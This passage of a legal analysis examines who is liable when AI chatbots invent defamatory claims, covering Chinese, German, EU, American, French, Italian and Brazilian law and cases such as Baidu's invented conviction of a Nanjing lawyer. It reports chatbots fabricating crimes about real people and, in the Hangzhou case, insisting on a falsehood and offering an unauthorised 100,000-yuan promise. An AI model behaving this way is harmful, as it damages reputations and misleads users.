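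The opponents have the better case on the teacher's facts. A parent who types in her name and asks what she is like as a teacher has not told the AI that she was convicted of assault. If the parent had pasted in a false report and asked for a summary, the company could more plausibly say that the accusation came from the user. Even then, under *Russmedia*, the company would still have to meet its duties under data protection law.

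### What a warning label changes

Labelling a text as AI-generated might affect whether readers take it as a statement of fact. But it did not help xAI that people knew an AI had written the post about Campact. LG Hamburg found no reason to think that users discount such posts, and noted that Grok described its own statements as based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight.

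The Munich judges compared Google's summary with a magazine cover. German courts hold publishers liable for a false cover line that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the cover. The courts apply the same rule to website teasers. The judges reasoned that an AI summary is also complete in itself, so the links beside it do not change its meaning. They added that if everyone knew they had to check each summary against its sources, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The American court that dismissed Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI was more willing to assume that readers doubt what a chatbot tells them.

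A general warning about AI mistakes does not change what an accusation means. To help the company, a warning would probably have to address the accusation itself, such as "we found no source for this conviction". A company that could add that sentence could instead leave the accusation out.

The user's request can affect an output's meaning more than any label. Cheng discusses an example from the American scholars Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in which people question a chatbot about a man named Brian Lee. If they ask for information about him, or which crimes he has committed, and it reports a robbery, it has made a false statement of fact. If they ask for a story in which he commits a robbery, they know the result is fiction. A request for facts to support the claim that he robbed someone on a certain evening is harder to classify, because the user may believe the claim or want help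 making it up. Anyone who passes the story on without saying it is fiction may be liable, but Cheng would not hold the AI company liable for what that person did.

### An answer that nobody else has seen

A claim for lost reputation requires publication, meaning that someone other than the victim has read the statement. This is hard to show when people find a falsehood by looking themselves up. Some American scholars would infer publication because the chatbot is open to everyone and others could receive the same answer. Cheng disagrees because users phrase their questions differently, the system adapts to them, and developers keep updating it, so a second person may never see the falsehood. Cheng would make an exception where there is evidence that others have seen the answer or a considerable likelihood that they will, as with a public figure who attracts great attention.

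She also could not create the missing audience by sending the false answer to others herself. In Cheng's view, a person who does this has caused the harm deliberately and cannot hold the company liable for it. A parent who repeats the accusation makes a new publication, and is liable if they knew or should have known that it was false or did not make reasonable checks.

Someone who is the only reader of an AI output about them still has remedies. Under Chinese law, a claim to stop or prevent a violation of personality rights requires neither fault nor damage, and the law on personal information gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

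### Host or speaker in Chinese law

Under Articles 1195 to 1197 of China's Civil Code, an online service provider is liable for a user's wrong if it knew or should have known of it and did not act. If it ignores a proper notice, it is liable with the user for the additional harm. A chatbot company that could rely on these rules would owe the teacher nothing for the first ten people who read the falsehood about her, unless it knew or should have known about it earlier.

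Cheng argues that a chatbot company cannot rely on the notice rules, which protect services that transmit or store what their users have created, because the company takes part in creating the content. An AI system has no legal personality and no assets, so its output must belong in law to a person or an organisation. The company influences that output before any user types a question, for example when it instructs the people who label training data, whose errors and prejudices can end up in the answers. Chinese regulations also require providers to improve the accuracy of their training data, check samples of the labelling, and stop and remove illegal content that they discover, which would make little sense if they only carried other people's content.

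Xu Wei, another Chinese scholar whom Cheng cites, objects that a chatbot provider has less control over its output than an online publisher has over its articles. Chinese law also has few rules on the liability of online publishers, so Xu thinks that putting AI companies in that category would disrupt the existing system. Xu is right about control, since no one at the company can predict each answer. But the company is still not a carrier, because a carrier transmits other people's messages.

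American scholars have a similar dispute over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Supporters of immunity say that a language model only rearranges other people's material, much as a library makes other people's books available. Eugene Volokh replies that someone who composes a libel by copying single words from other texts has still written it. He also argues, in a point close to the Munich judges' last argument, that immunity for AI output would leave the victim with nobody to sue, whereas Section 230 traditionally left the original speaker liable, at least in theory.

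Cheng does not conclude that the provider must pay for every false answer. The user may have provoked it, a third party may have planted false data, or the error may have been impossible to prevent with the technology of the time. Cheng would consider these possibilities mainly when deciding whether the provider was at fault.

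## Proving fault, causation and harm

Suppose a court accepts that the chatbot's sentence about the teacher's conviction is the company's own statement. To win compensation under the ordinary law of personality rights, she still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the sentence and the harm. The company holds almost all the evidence of how the chatbot came to write that sentence.

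### Care when nobody chose the words

Section 276 of the German Civil Code defines negligence as a failure to take the care that the situation requires. A court can ask what a newspaper editor checked before printing a sentence. Nobody at a chatbot company reads the chatbot's sentence before the user does, so the court has to judge the company's testing and its response to complaints instead.

In China, the victim normally has to prove fault. Cheng proposes that courts first ask whether the provider broke a statutory duty, such as those on the quality of training data, and treat any breach as negligence. Most of these duties require proper effort rather than a correct result, so a false answer does not prove a breach. If the provider met them all, the court should ask whether it could have prevented the falsehood with the technology of the time. Cheng treats a provider as acting intentionally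 if it knows, or ought to know, that its model produces defamatory statements and does nothing. Lawyers would usually call a provider that only ought to have known negligent, but Cheng's point about actual knowledge is sound.

The care a provider owes also depends on whether the chatbot searched the web. If it did, Cheng compares the provider to someone who republishes other people's reports and must take reasonable steps to check them. A working link to a page that supports the answer satisfies this duty, because no company can verify the whole internet. A link that does not exist, or a quotation that appears in no accessible source, shows negligence. If the user left the search function off, Cheng thinks the court should take into account how hard it is to eliminate hallucinations.

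That allowance seems too generous in the teacher's case because it gives the company the easier standard for its less reliable mode. A model trained on two or three mentions of her name has no basis for any statement about her criminal record, and the company could have made it search or decline to answer. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute in Beijing, and other academics cited in Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) similarly would accept light checks on everyday information but require an authoritative database or several independent sources before a system links a person to a crime.

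### The wrong campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, decided China's first case over an AI hallucination. Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he pasted in details from the university's website, the chatbot said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

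The court held that the promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent, that the company had not used the model to make an offer, and that nobody could reasonably rely on a promise the model had generated at random.

The court applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code to the chatbot's wrong information, instead of the stricter rules for defective products. It classed the chatbot as a service with no fixed purpose and no workable quality standard. It also thought that information is not usually dangerous in itself, that providers cannot fully foresee or control what a model writes, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

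The judges then described three duties. Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. They must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and add a specific warning when a question concerns someone's safety or property. They must also use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher technical standard.

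The company proved that it had taken care by showing warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also showed that its system retrieved source documents before answering and had several layers of safeguards, and that the model had been through the required state security assessment. The court found no fault. The user also failed to prove harm and causation, because he had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the error had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed, and the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect.

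The Hangzhou court's reasoning applies only partly to the teacher. The user there complained of a financial disadvantage, so the court could call the company's conduct wrongful only if it had broken a duty of care. Reputation is a protected right, and a false accusation of a crime violates it without proof of such a breach. The warnings were also aimed at the chatbot's user and gave him a reason to check the university's website. The teacher never used the chatbot, so a warning could help her only indirectly, by making some parents less likely to believe the answer.

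The teacher's best argument rests on the duty to screen out prohibited content. In a comment published with Song and Wu's account, Cheng describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system produces such content. China's rules on generative AI forbid providers to infringe other people's reputation. If an invented conviction counts as prohibited content, the teacher has almost nothing left to prove on fault. If it counts only as inaccurate content, the company can defend itself by showing that it used industry-standard safeguards. The Hangzhou court did not have to decide which category defamation falls into. In Cheng's own article, the duties to prevent false output require only proper effort.

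### The convicted lawyer in Nanjing

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing who regularly searched for his own name, found in September 2024 that the search engine Baidu was suggesting queries such as how many years he had been sentenced to and when he had left prison. On 27 September he sent a lawyer's letter to Baidu's legal department. He also complained through the company's hotline and e-mail address and a Beijing government hotline. Three days after sending the letter, he searched for the length of his sentence. Baidu's AI answer was that he had been sentenced to three years for causing an explosion, and it included a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe.

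网易's *AI智能回答"误称律师"获刑三年"被认定侵权* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal, describes how the mistake arose. The answer linked to a criminal judgment against another man called Li Xiaoliang, and Baidu conceded on appeal that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a page about his namesake. When asked instead how long he had been out of prison, the same system correctly answered that he was a practising lawyer and that nothing indicated he had ever been in custody.

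Baidu argued that the content came from third-party websites and depended on the words Li had typed, and that the system had given "sentenced" more weight than "lawyer". It called the error a rare, unforeseeable accident of an early stage of the technology, and asked the court to treat it as a neutral technology provider. Li replied that he had clicked on a query Baidu suggested, and would hardly have thought of searching for his own prison sentence.

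The court in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area found Baidu at fault, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed its appeal. The judges relied on the fact that Baidu's own AI had combined the text with the picture, which made it clear whom the accusation concerned. They did not hold Baidu liable for the suggested queries. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told Legal Daily that the decisive point was whether Baidu had done what it should, not whether it could foresee this particular error. Xu considered a false criminal record an obvious risk that Baidu was able to guard against.

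Baidu's link worked and the page behind it was apparently accurate, so the company had done enough on a literal reading of Cheng's test. The error was attributing the page to the wrong man. A court applying the test should therefore ask whether the linked page supports the statement about this person. Baidu could have run that check itself, as LG München I said of Google's summaries.

Li had asked for the deletion of all the false information, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and a sum for mental distress. He got a written apology, addressed to him, and no money. Legal Daily reports that the court refused compensation because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. Those reasons are unconvincing. The state of the technology is relevant to whether Baidu was careless, and the court had already decided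 that it was. It does not affect how many working days Li lost. A better reason would have been that Li had not proved the loss, or that his distress fell short of the "serious" level that Article 1183 requires.

Baidu did not apologise within the ten days allowed, so Li had to apply for enforcement. By 22 September 2026 he had received a letter of apology, in which Baidu expressed regret for the trouble and described hallucinations as hard to avoid anywhere in the world. Baidu has asked for a retrial. Its chatbot now returns a message that it can find nothing about Li, though it answers questions about other lawyers, and he is considering another lawsuit over that.

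MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as holding providers accountable without imposing strict liability. That fits the reported reasoning, but the court seems to have inferred fault largely from how the answer was produced. The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, examined the company's safeguards one by one. If other courts follow Nanjing, a company whose AI invents a conviction will find it hard to avoid liability by listing its precautions.

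### Notice after the Supreme People's Court's guidance

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, summarised in its *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The guidance keeps fault-based liability as the general rule. The provider of a generative AI system that violates someone's personality rights is liable for the damage if the provider received notice and did not promptly take measures such as stopping the output.

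Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot know in advance what every user will type, and that the volume of output is too large to check each answer before it appears. Once the victim has complained, however, the provider can and should act.

The guidance leaves open whether a careless provider can be liable for harm that occurred before any notice. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the court system's newspaper, People's Court Daily, describes the guidance as applying the notice-and-takedown rule for online platforms by reference, which suggests that the provider cannot be liable for such harm. According to the newspaper's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the drafters thought that harm from generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online infringement. Cheng had argued the opposite six months earlier, reasoning that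 a provider helps to create the content.

Under the guidance, a Chinese court would probably count only the 30 people who read the accusation after the teacher's notice. Zhou's argument about volume is a good reason not to require a company to check every answer by hand, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have programmed its system not to accuse people of crimes without a source.

### Two American cases on warnings and notice

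In May 2025, a state court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, rejected Walters's case against OpenAI on three grounds. ChatGPT had produced the false accusation of embezzlement when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked it to summarise a lawsuit. One ground was that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. He had the real court document, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the link he supplied, and he found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

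On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability. Walters was also a public figure, so American law required him to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but nobody at OpenAI knew of the statement.

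The remaining ground was damage. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and Riehl had not believed the story. Walters also could not claim punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The teacher is better placed than Walters on each point. She is a private person, the parents had no court file to compare with the answer, and she complained on day 5. But Walters lost on negligence, and his case shows that proving chatbots hallucinate isn't enough. She needs an expert who can name a precaution that this company did not take and that comparable companies take, or could take at reasonable cost.

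Notice is central to the case of Robby Starbuck, an American activist against corporate diversity programmes. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had falsely linked him to sexual crimes and kept producing falsehoods about him after he complained. Google answered that hallucinations are a well-known problem, which it discloses and works to reduce. In July 2026 the court allowed the claim to proceed. It decided only that the alleged facts would justify a claim if true, so Starbuck must still prove Google's fault. Because he says he complained to Google, he can try to show knowledge in a way that Walters could not.

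Li's case raises the question of how specific a notice has to be. If the teacher reports the invented conviction and the chatbot later writes that she was dismissed for theft, the company can argue that it had no notice of the theft claim. She would then have to send a new letter for every new falsehood. It would be fairer to treat her first letter as notice that the system invents crimes about her, much as Li's letter about suggested queries gave Baidu reason to check everything its system produced under his name.

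### Two causal links

The teacher has to connect the company's carelessness to the sentence, and the sentence to her harm.

For the first link, a court asks what would have happened if the company had taken proper care. Suppose experts agree that reasonable testing before launch would have prevented three in four of the false answers. Seven or eight of the ten people who read the accusation before her notice then did so because of the company's negligence, but nobody can tell which ones. An English court needs to find only that a causal link is more likely than not, so 75 per cent is enough. German judges must be convinced enough to leave no reasonable doubt for practical purposes, so they might reject the claim for each of the ten. If they treat the 40 answers as one continuing violation, the problem is smaller, because negligence then clearly contributed to the violation and German procedure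 lets judges estimate the extent of the damage.

After day 5 the link is simple. A filter on her name would have stopped every one of the later answers.

Whether an AI's answer caused harm depends on what readers believed and did. The Nanjing judges reasoned that an answer linking a lawyer's photograph to a prison sentence necessarily lowers his standing, and press accounts of the case mention no reader other than Li. A court that followed them would require little evidence from the teacher, while one that followed the Georgia judge would want a parent to testify that they believed the answer.

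Victims of defamation on social media can use hostile comments as evidence of harm. In a case reported in 北京互联网法院's *AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), a man asked an AI system for a script about a live-streaming presenter who had died, and posted a video based on it. The script claimed that the presenter's team had pressed him to keep broadcasting against medical advice. Hostile comments under the video about the presenter's agency helped to convince the Beijing Internet Court that the agency's reputation had suffered. A private chat has no public comments, so the teacher has to find other evidence, such as a parent's request to move a child to another class soon after asking the chatbot about the teacher.

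### Capturing an answer that changes

A parent's screenshot is useful evidence, but it seldom shows the whole conversation, which can change what the accusation means. The parent should save the complete exchange with the date, the name of the model and whether web search was on, and be ready to testify. In the Beijing case, the man who posted the video gave the court a screen recording of his session, which showed his first instruction, his request to add press reports and the AI system's searches. The court accepted that account of how the text arose but still held him liable because he had not checked the text or named a source. He had to apologise and pay some compensation, more than Baidu had to pay Li.

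Repeating the question can show that the false accusation was not a one-off. If it appears with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance takes 14 attempts if one answer in five is false, and 149 if one in fifty is. The teacher should record the harmless answers too, since they show how often the system goes wrong, and should run the test before the company updates the model, because a clean result after the update proves very little about day 1.

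Such a test also gives a rough estimate of how many people saw the accusation. If the company admits that 200 people asked about her and a fifth of the test answers contain the accusation, about 40 people probably read it. This assumes that the parents asked roughly the same question as she did. Asking the chatbot for the number is useless, because a language model normally has no access to other users' conversations and may make up an answer.

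### Getting the logs

The company's logs would settle most of these points. They can show who asked what and when, in what exact words, and how the system replied. The complaint records show when someone at the company first read her letter. American claimants can demand such documents before trial, so the Delaware ruling helps Starbuck considerably even if he ultimately loses.

Civil-law courts have no equally broad procedure. A German court can order a party to produce specific documents that someone has referred to, but it does not let claimants search a company's files. But it can expect more detail from a party that alone knows the facts. If the teacher explains why she cannot know how the company tested its chatbot, the company has to describe its testing. If it refuses, the court may treat her allegation as admitted. If it gives a plausible description, she still bears the burden of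 proof.

Data protection law gives her a separate route. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include answers about her. The Court of Justice of the EU also held in 2023 that people are in principle entitled to know who has received their data. The company may object that naming the 40 readers would reveal what they asked. For most purposes, though, she needs only the number, dates and wording of the answers, which the company can supply without naming anyone.

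She has to act quickly, because if the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the earliest answers will be gone before most lawyers have drafted a claim. The GDPR lets a person ask a company to keep data that she needs for a legal claim, and she could include that request in her letter on day 5. Cheng notes that China's rules on synthetic content require providers to keep relevant network logs.

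Companies also need records because they have to show what precautions they took. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advises providers in China to keep logs of incidents, dated versions of their warnings and user terms, and a documented process for complaints. The dates matter because a warning is not evidence that the provider took care before adding it.

The Chinese guidance eases the claimant's burden of proof most in copyright cases. The claimant only has to show that the AI system generated the text or picture and that it closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, a senior judge quoted in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), explained that AI is complex and opaque and that only the developer can obtain such evidence. A defamation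 claimant cannot obtain it either, yet the reported rules on personality rights contain no similar provision.

### The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with some of these difficulties. It would have left national rules on fault in place but changed how claimants prove their case.

Under one part, a court could order a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, as defined in the EU's AI Act, if the claimant had a plausible case and the company had refused to hand the evidence over. The order had to stay within limits that protected trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care, though the company could try to disprove this.

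The other part was a presumption of causation. The claimant had to show that the defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced what the system produced, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output, unless the defendant disproved it. For systems not classified as high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove that link.

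The teacher would have gained little from the proposal. She could not have used the disclosure rule to get the logs, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. To use the presumption, she would first have had to prove the breach, which is the hardest part of her case. The presumption would have helped most with the ten early readers, where three in four false answers were avoidable and a German court might otherwise find the causal link unproved. A 2024 study published by the European Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, which would have covered chatbots like the one in her case.

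The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Industry groups and several governments had argued that the directive would add more rules before anyone knew how the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive would work. Its defenders replied that victims would now face different rules of proof in every member state. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed lobbying by technology companies.

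The overlap argument is weak for injuries to reputation. The revised Product Liability Directive has rules on disclosure and presumptions much like the abandoned ones, but it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A teacher whose reputation was ruined by an accusation cannot use it unless the accusation also made her ill.

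## Liability without fault

If the teacher cannot prove that the chatbot company was careless, she might look for a rule that does not require such proof. A driver whose brakes fail can claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone at the factory made a mistake. The EU is now extending that kind of liability to AI systems, and several civil codes contain even broader no-fault rules. However, legislators wrote most of these rules with physical injury and property damage in mind, so they are poorly suited to the harm caused by an invented conviction.

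### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, however careful they were. Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. The directive also covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it in the course of business.

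The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports an official correction. A chatbot already on the market can come under the new rules later if its developer substantially modifies it, such as through an update. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, but the developer could argue that it foresaw such changes in its original risk assessment, in which case they may not count as substantial modifications.

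A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are "entitled to expect". Judges consider what the public at large may expect, given the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

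The rule on when a product is assessed also helps victims. According to the notes to the German government's bill on the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a court must judge the product as of the time of the harm if the manufacturer could still update it then. A chatbot company therefore could not defend itself by pointing to the filters available when it launched the service.

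Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would give a chatbot company little protection, because developers have long known that chatbots invent facts about people, even though they have not found a way to prevent this completely.

The company would have a better argument in the directive's preamble, which excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The Court of Justice had already taken this view in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The judges held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

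The company would say that the chatbot's claim about the teacher's conviction is also just false information. The teacher could reply that she is complaining about the program, which, according to the preamble, can cause damage "through its execution". Her reading is probably better, because a person wrote the sentence that the newspaper printed, while the program produced the chatbot's sentence by running. The German bill's notes on software repeat the exclusion of information but don't discuss generated text, so the courts will have to decide.

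### The closed list of damage

Even if the chatbot is defective, the teacher can claim only for damage on the directive's list:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

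According to the preamble, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". That passage doesn't mention honour or reputation, but the list of compensable damage is closed and doesn't include the teacher's loss of standing. She can still claim under national personality law and under Article 82 of the GDPR, which presumes fault.

She could use the directive if the accusation made her ill. A doctor would have to certify a recognised condition, such as clinical depression, that affects her general state of health and could require treatment. Shame and a few sleepless nights would not be enough. She could then claim the cost of therapy, her lost earnings and, as far as national law allows, non-material loss resulting from the illness, such as pain and suffering. She could claim even though she had never used the chatbot, because the directive protects any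 natural person injured by a defective product.

The award would be for the depression, so a colleague who faced the same accusation without falling ill would get nothing. But the award could exceed one for defamation. Under the Milan tables, a permanent 10 per cent disability can lead to an award of about €24,700, compared with the €14,000 suggested earlier for the injury to her reputation.

She would still have to prove the defect and the causal link. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume them once she shows that they are likely, and it can order the company to disclose evidence. These rules would help her most in linking the sentence to the system's design. She might have more trouble linking her depression to the sentence, since the company could point to stress at work or an earlier illness. Under the directive, a third party's contribution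 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the company could not pay less on the ground that parents had repeated the accusation.

The company might also argue that a chatbot's safety concerns only the people who use it, not the feelings of strangers. The directive's wording does not make that distinction. It is foreseeable that parents will ask a chatbot about teachers, and that a false report of violence against a child could make the accused teacher ill. A judge might still hesitate to treat every falsehood that causes depression as a safety defect, because product liability would then become a form of defamation law for people with a diagnosed illness.

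### Uneven transposition

A directive does not normally bind private companies until a member state writes it into national law, and all 27 have to do so by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others, including Italy, had draft laws, and seven, including France, had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

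Germany has since completed its law, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian communications consultant. Austria had only a ministry draft. Consultation on it ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim there cannot sue a company directly under the directive.

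States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. They keep their own rules on compensation for non-material loss, so compensation for the same depression will differ between countries. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for the presumptions of defect and causation, which may conflict with the directive.

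### French liability for things

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. Since the Jand'heur judgment of 1930, about a lorry that overturned and injured a girl, keepers have not been able to escape liability by proving they were careful. They must prove an outside cause that they could neither foresee nor prevent.

The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The Cour de cassation set out this definition in 1941, when it held that a doctor whose car had been stolen was no longer its keeper. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the court accepted that a manufacturer might remain the keeper of a product's internal structure while someone else handled it. This distinction fits a chatbot quite well, because a user controls the conversation but cannot change the model.

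It is less clear whether a model is a "thing". The article does not limit the word to physical objects. The French justice ministry published a reform draft in 2017 that would have added this limit, but it never became law. The proposed change suggests that there was some doubt about the existing text.

For the teacher, the press statute of 1881 is a greater obstacle. The full court of the Cour de cassation held in 2000 that victims cannot use the code's general fault rule to claim compensation for abuses of free expression that the statute covers. That reasoning should also exclude Article 1242, because otherwise claimants could avoid the statute's three-month time limit by suing over the machine instead of the words. Someone whose privacy a chatbot invades hardly needs Article 1242, since Article 9 already gives a right to reparation once the invasion is established. Article 1242 therefore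 adds very little for dignitary harm, even if software counts as a thing.

### Dangerous activities in Italy

Under Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code, anyone who causes damage in an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used must compensate the victim, unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the damage. Strictly speaking, this only reverses the burden of proof, but the defence is so demanding that few defendants succeed with it.

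Ugo Ruffolo, an Italian private-law scholar, has argued that the article can cover harm from AI systems. Courts have applied it beyond explosives and heavy machinery. In 2009 the Corte di Cassazione applied it to the production and sale of cigarettes, which harm people slowly and through ordinary use.

An even closer precedent comes from data protection law. Until 2018, Article 15 of Italy's privacy code made anyone who caused damage by processing personal data liable under the dangerous-activity rule of Article 2050, including for non-material damage. The legislature repealed the provision when it adapted Italian law to the GDPR, whose own presumption of fault replaced it.

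The teacher could use this history to argue that Article 2050 can cover the harm from a false criminal record. She would still have to persuade a judge that running a chatbot is a dangerous activity. Most answers harm nobody, and an activity is not dangerous just because it sometimes goes wrong. Her argument would be stronger against a service that invents convictions for a noticeable share of the private individuals people ask about than against chatbots in general.

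If she succeeded, the company would have to show that it had taken all suitable measures to prevent the accusation. It almost certainly could not show this for the 16 days after her notice. The Corte di Cassazione has accepted since 2003 that compensation for non-material damage can be due where the law presumes fault, so relying on presumed fault would not block her claim, but she would still have to show a serious violation.

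### Risk and bystanders in Brazil

The teacher has the best prospects in Brazil. Article 927 of its Civil Code imposes liability without fault where an activity by its nature creates risk for the rights of others. Because the article protects rights in general, it, unlike the EU directive, does not exclude honour.

The STJ has been reluctant to apply this rule to online platforms. In a 2010 case about Orkut, Google's former social network, it held that offensive posts by users were not a risk inherent in the host's activity. When Brazil's Supreme Federal Court widened platforms' liability for user content in June 2025, it also ruled out strict liability. Both rulings concerned content posted by users. A company whose own system writes an accusation cannot rely on them as easily, because producing text is its activity.

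Brazil's consumer code of 1990 may be more useful. Article 14 makes providers liable, regardless of fault, for damage from defective services, and a service is defective if it lacks the safety that consumers may expect. Providers avoid liability if they prove that there was no defect or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. The STJ has held that a free internet service can fall under the code, because the provider earns money from it indirectly. The Hangzhou court's view that a chatbot is a service and not a product would therefore not protect the company from liability there.

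Article 17 extends this protection to every victim of the harmful event, whether or not they bought or used anything. The STJ has applied it to a resident of a street where an airliner crashed. The teacher would have the same status as that resident.

Cases about bank fraud come closer to her situation. Criminals use a stranger's identity to open an account or take out a loan, the debt goes unpaid, and the stranger ends up on a register of bad debtors. In 2011 the STJ held that banks are strictly liable for the resulting damage, because such fraud is a risk of their business. The victims had never dealt with the bank, yet its system had given other people a damaging falsehood about them. The analogy is good, although a debtors' register is meant to be relied on, and a chatbot company will insist that its answers are not.

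Fault would still affect how much she received, so a company that corrected its answer within an hour would owe compensation but probably less of it.

An AI bill introduced in Brazil's Senate in 2023, based on the work of a committee of jurists, would have imposed strict liability on suppliers and operators of high-risk systems and presumed fault for other AI systems. It expressly covered moral damage. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 dropped these rules and left liability to the civil and consumer codes.

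Germany and China have no comparable general clause, and German courts have long refused to extend their no-fault statutes by analogy.

### The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability point out that the company chooses what its chatbot will answer, can change it at any time and earns money from it, while the teacher has none of these advantages. It seems unfair that she should bear the loss from an error merely because the company was careful. Similarly, the preamble to the EU directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern production fairly.

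A company can also spread the loss across its users. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 5,000 people a year win an average of €5,000 each. That comes to €25 million, or 25 cents per user. Even if legal costs doubled that, users would hardly notice, whereas damage to a single victim's reputation may cost them much more than €5,000. A small developer with a few thousand users would find one such claim much harder to absorb.

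Victims cannot see inside the system, so they should not have to prove what went wrong. But a court could relieve them of that burden without strict liability, by presuming fault and letting the company disprove it, as Article 82 of the GDPR does. Strict liability makes a company pay even after it has disclosed its records and shown that it did everything reasonable. That needs a different justification, such as the company's control over the system or the spreading of loss.

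Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, has proposed an intermediate rule for AI agents. Whoever uses an agent would be liable for its wrongful decisions much as for those of a human assistant, but could not escape liability by showing careful selection and supervision. The landlord would be liable for the e-mail calling the flat applicant a thief, because a human assistant who sent it would have acted wrongfully. This rule suits false statements better than rules on dangerous things do, since the court looks at the wrong itself and does not have to decide whether writing e-mails is dangerous.

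### Errors and free speech

Opponents reply that some errors are unavoidable, and the Hangzhou judges feared that strict liability would hold back the industry for this reason. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech made the point mathematically in 2025. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the base model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result implies more errors about people who rarely appear in the data, such as schoolteachers.

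But the same researchers stressed that a model can avoid such errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain. A company can design its chatbot to do this, even though it cannot give the chatbot accurate information about every teacher. The errors therefore result largely from letting the system guess, and it is not obvious why the teacher should bear the harm.

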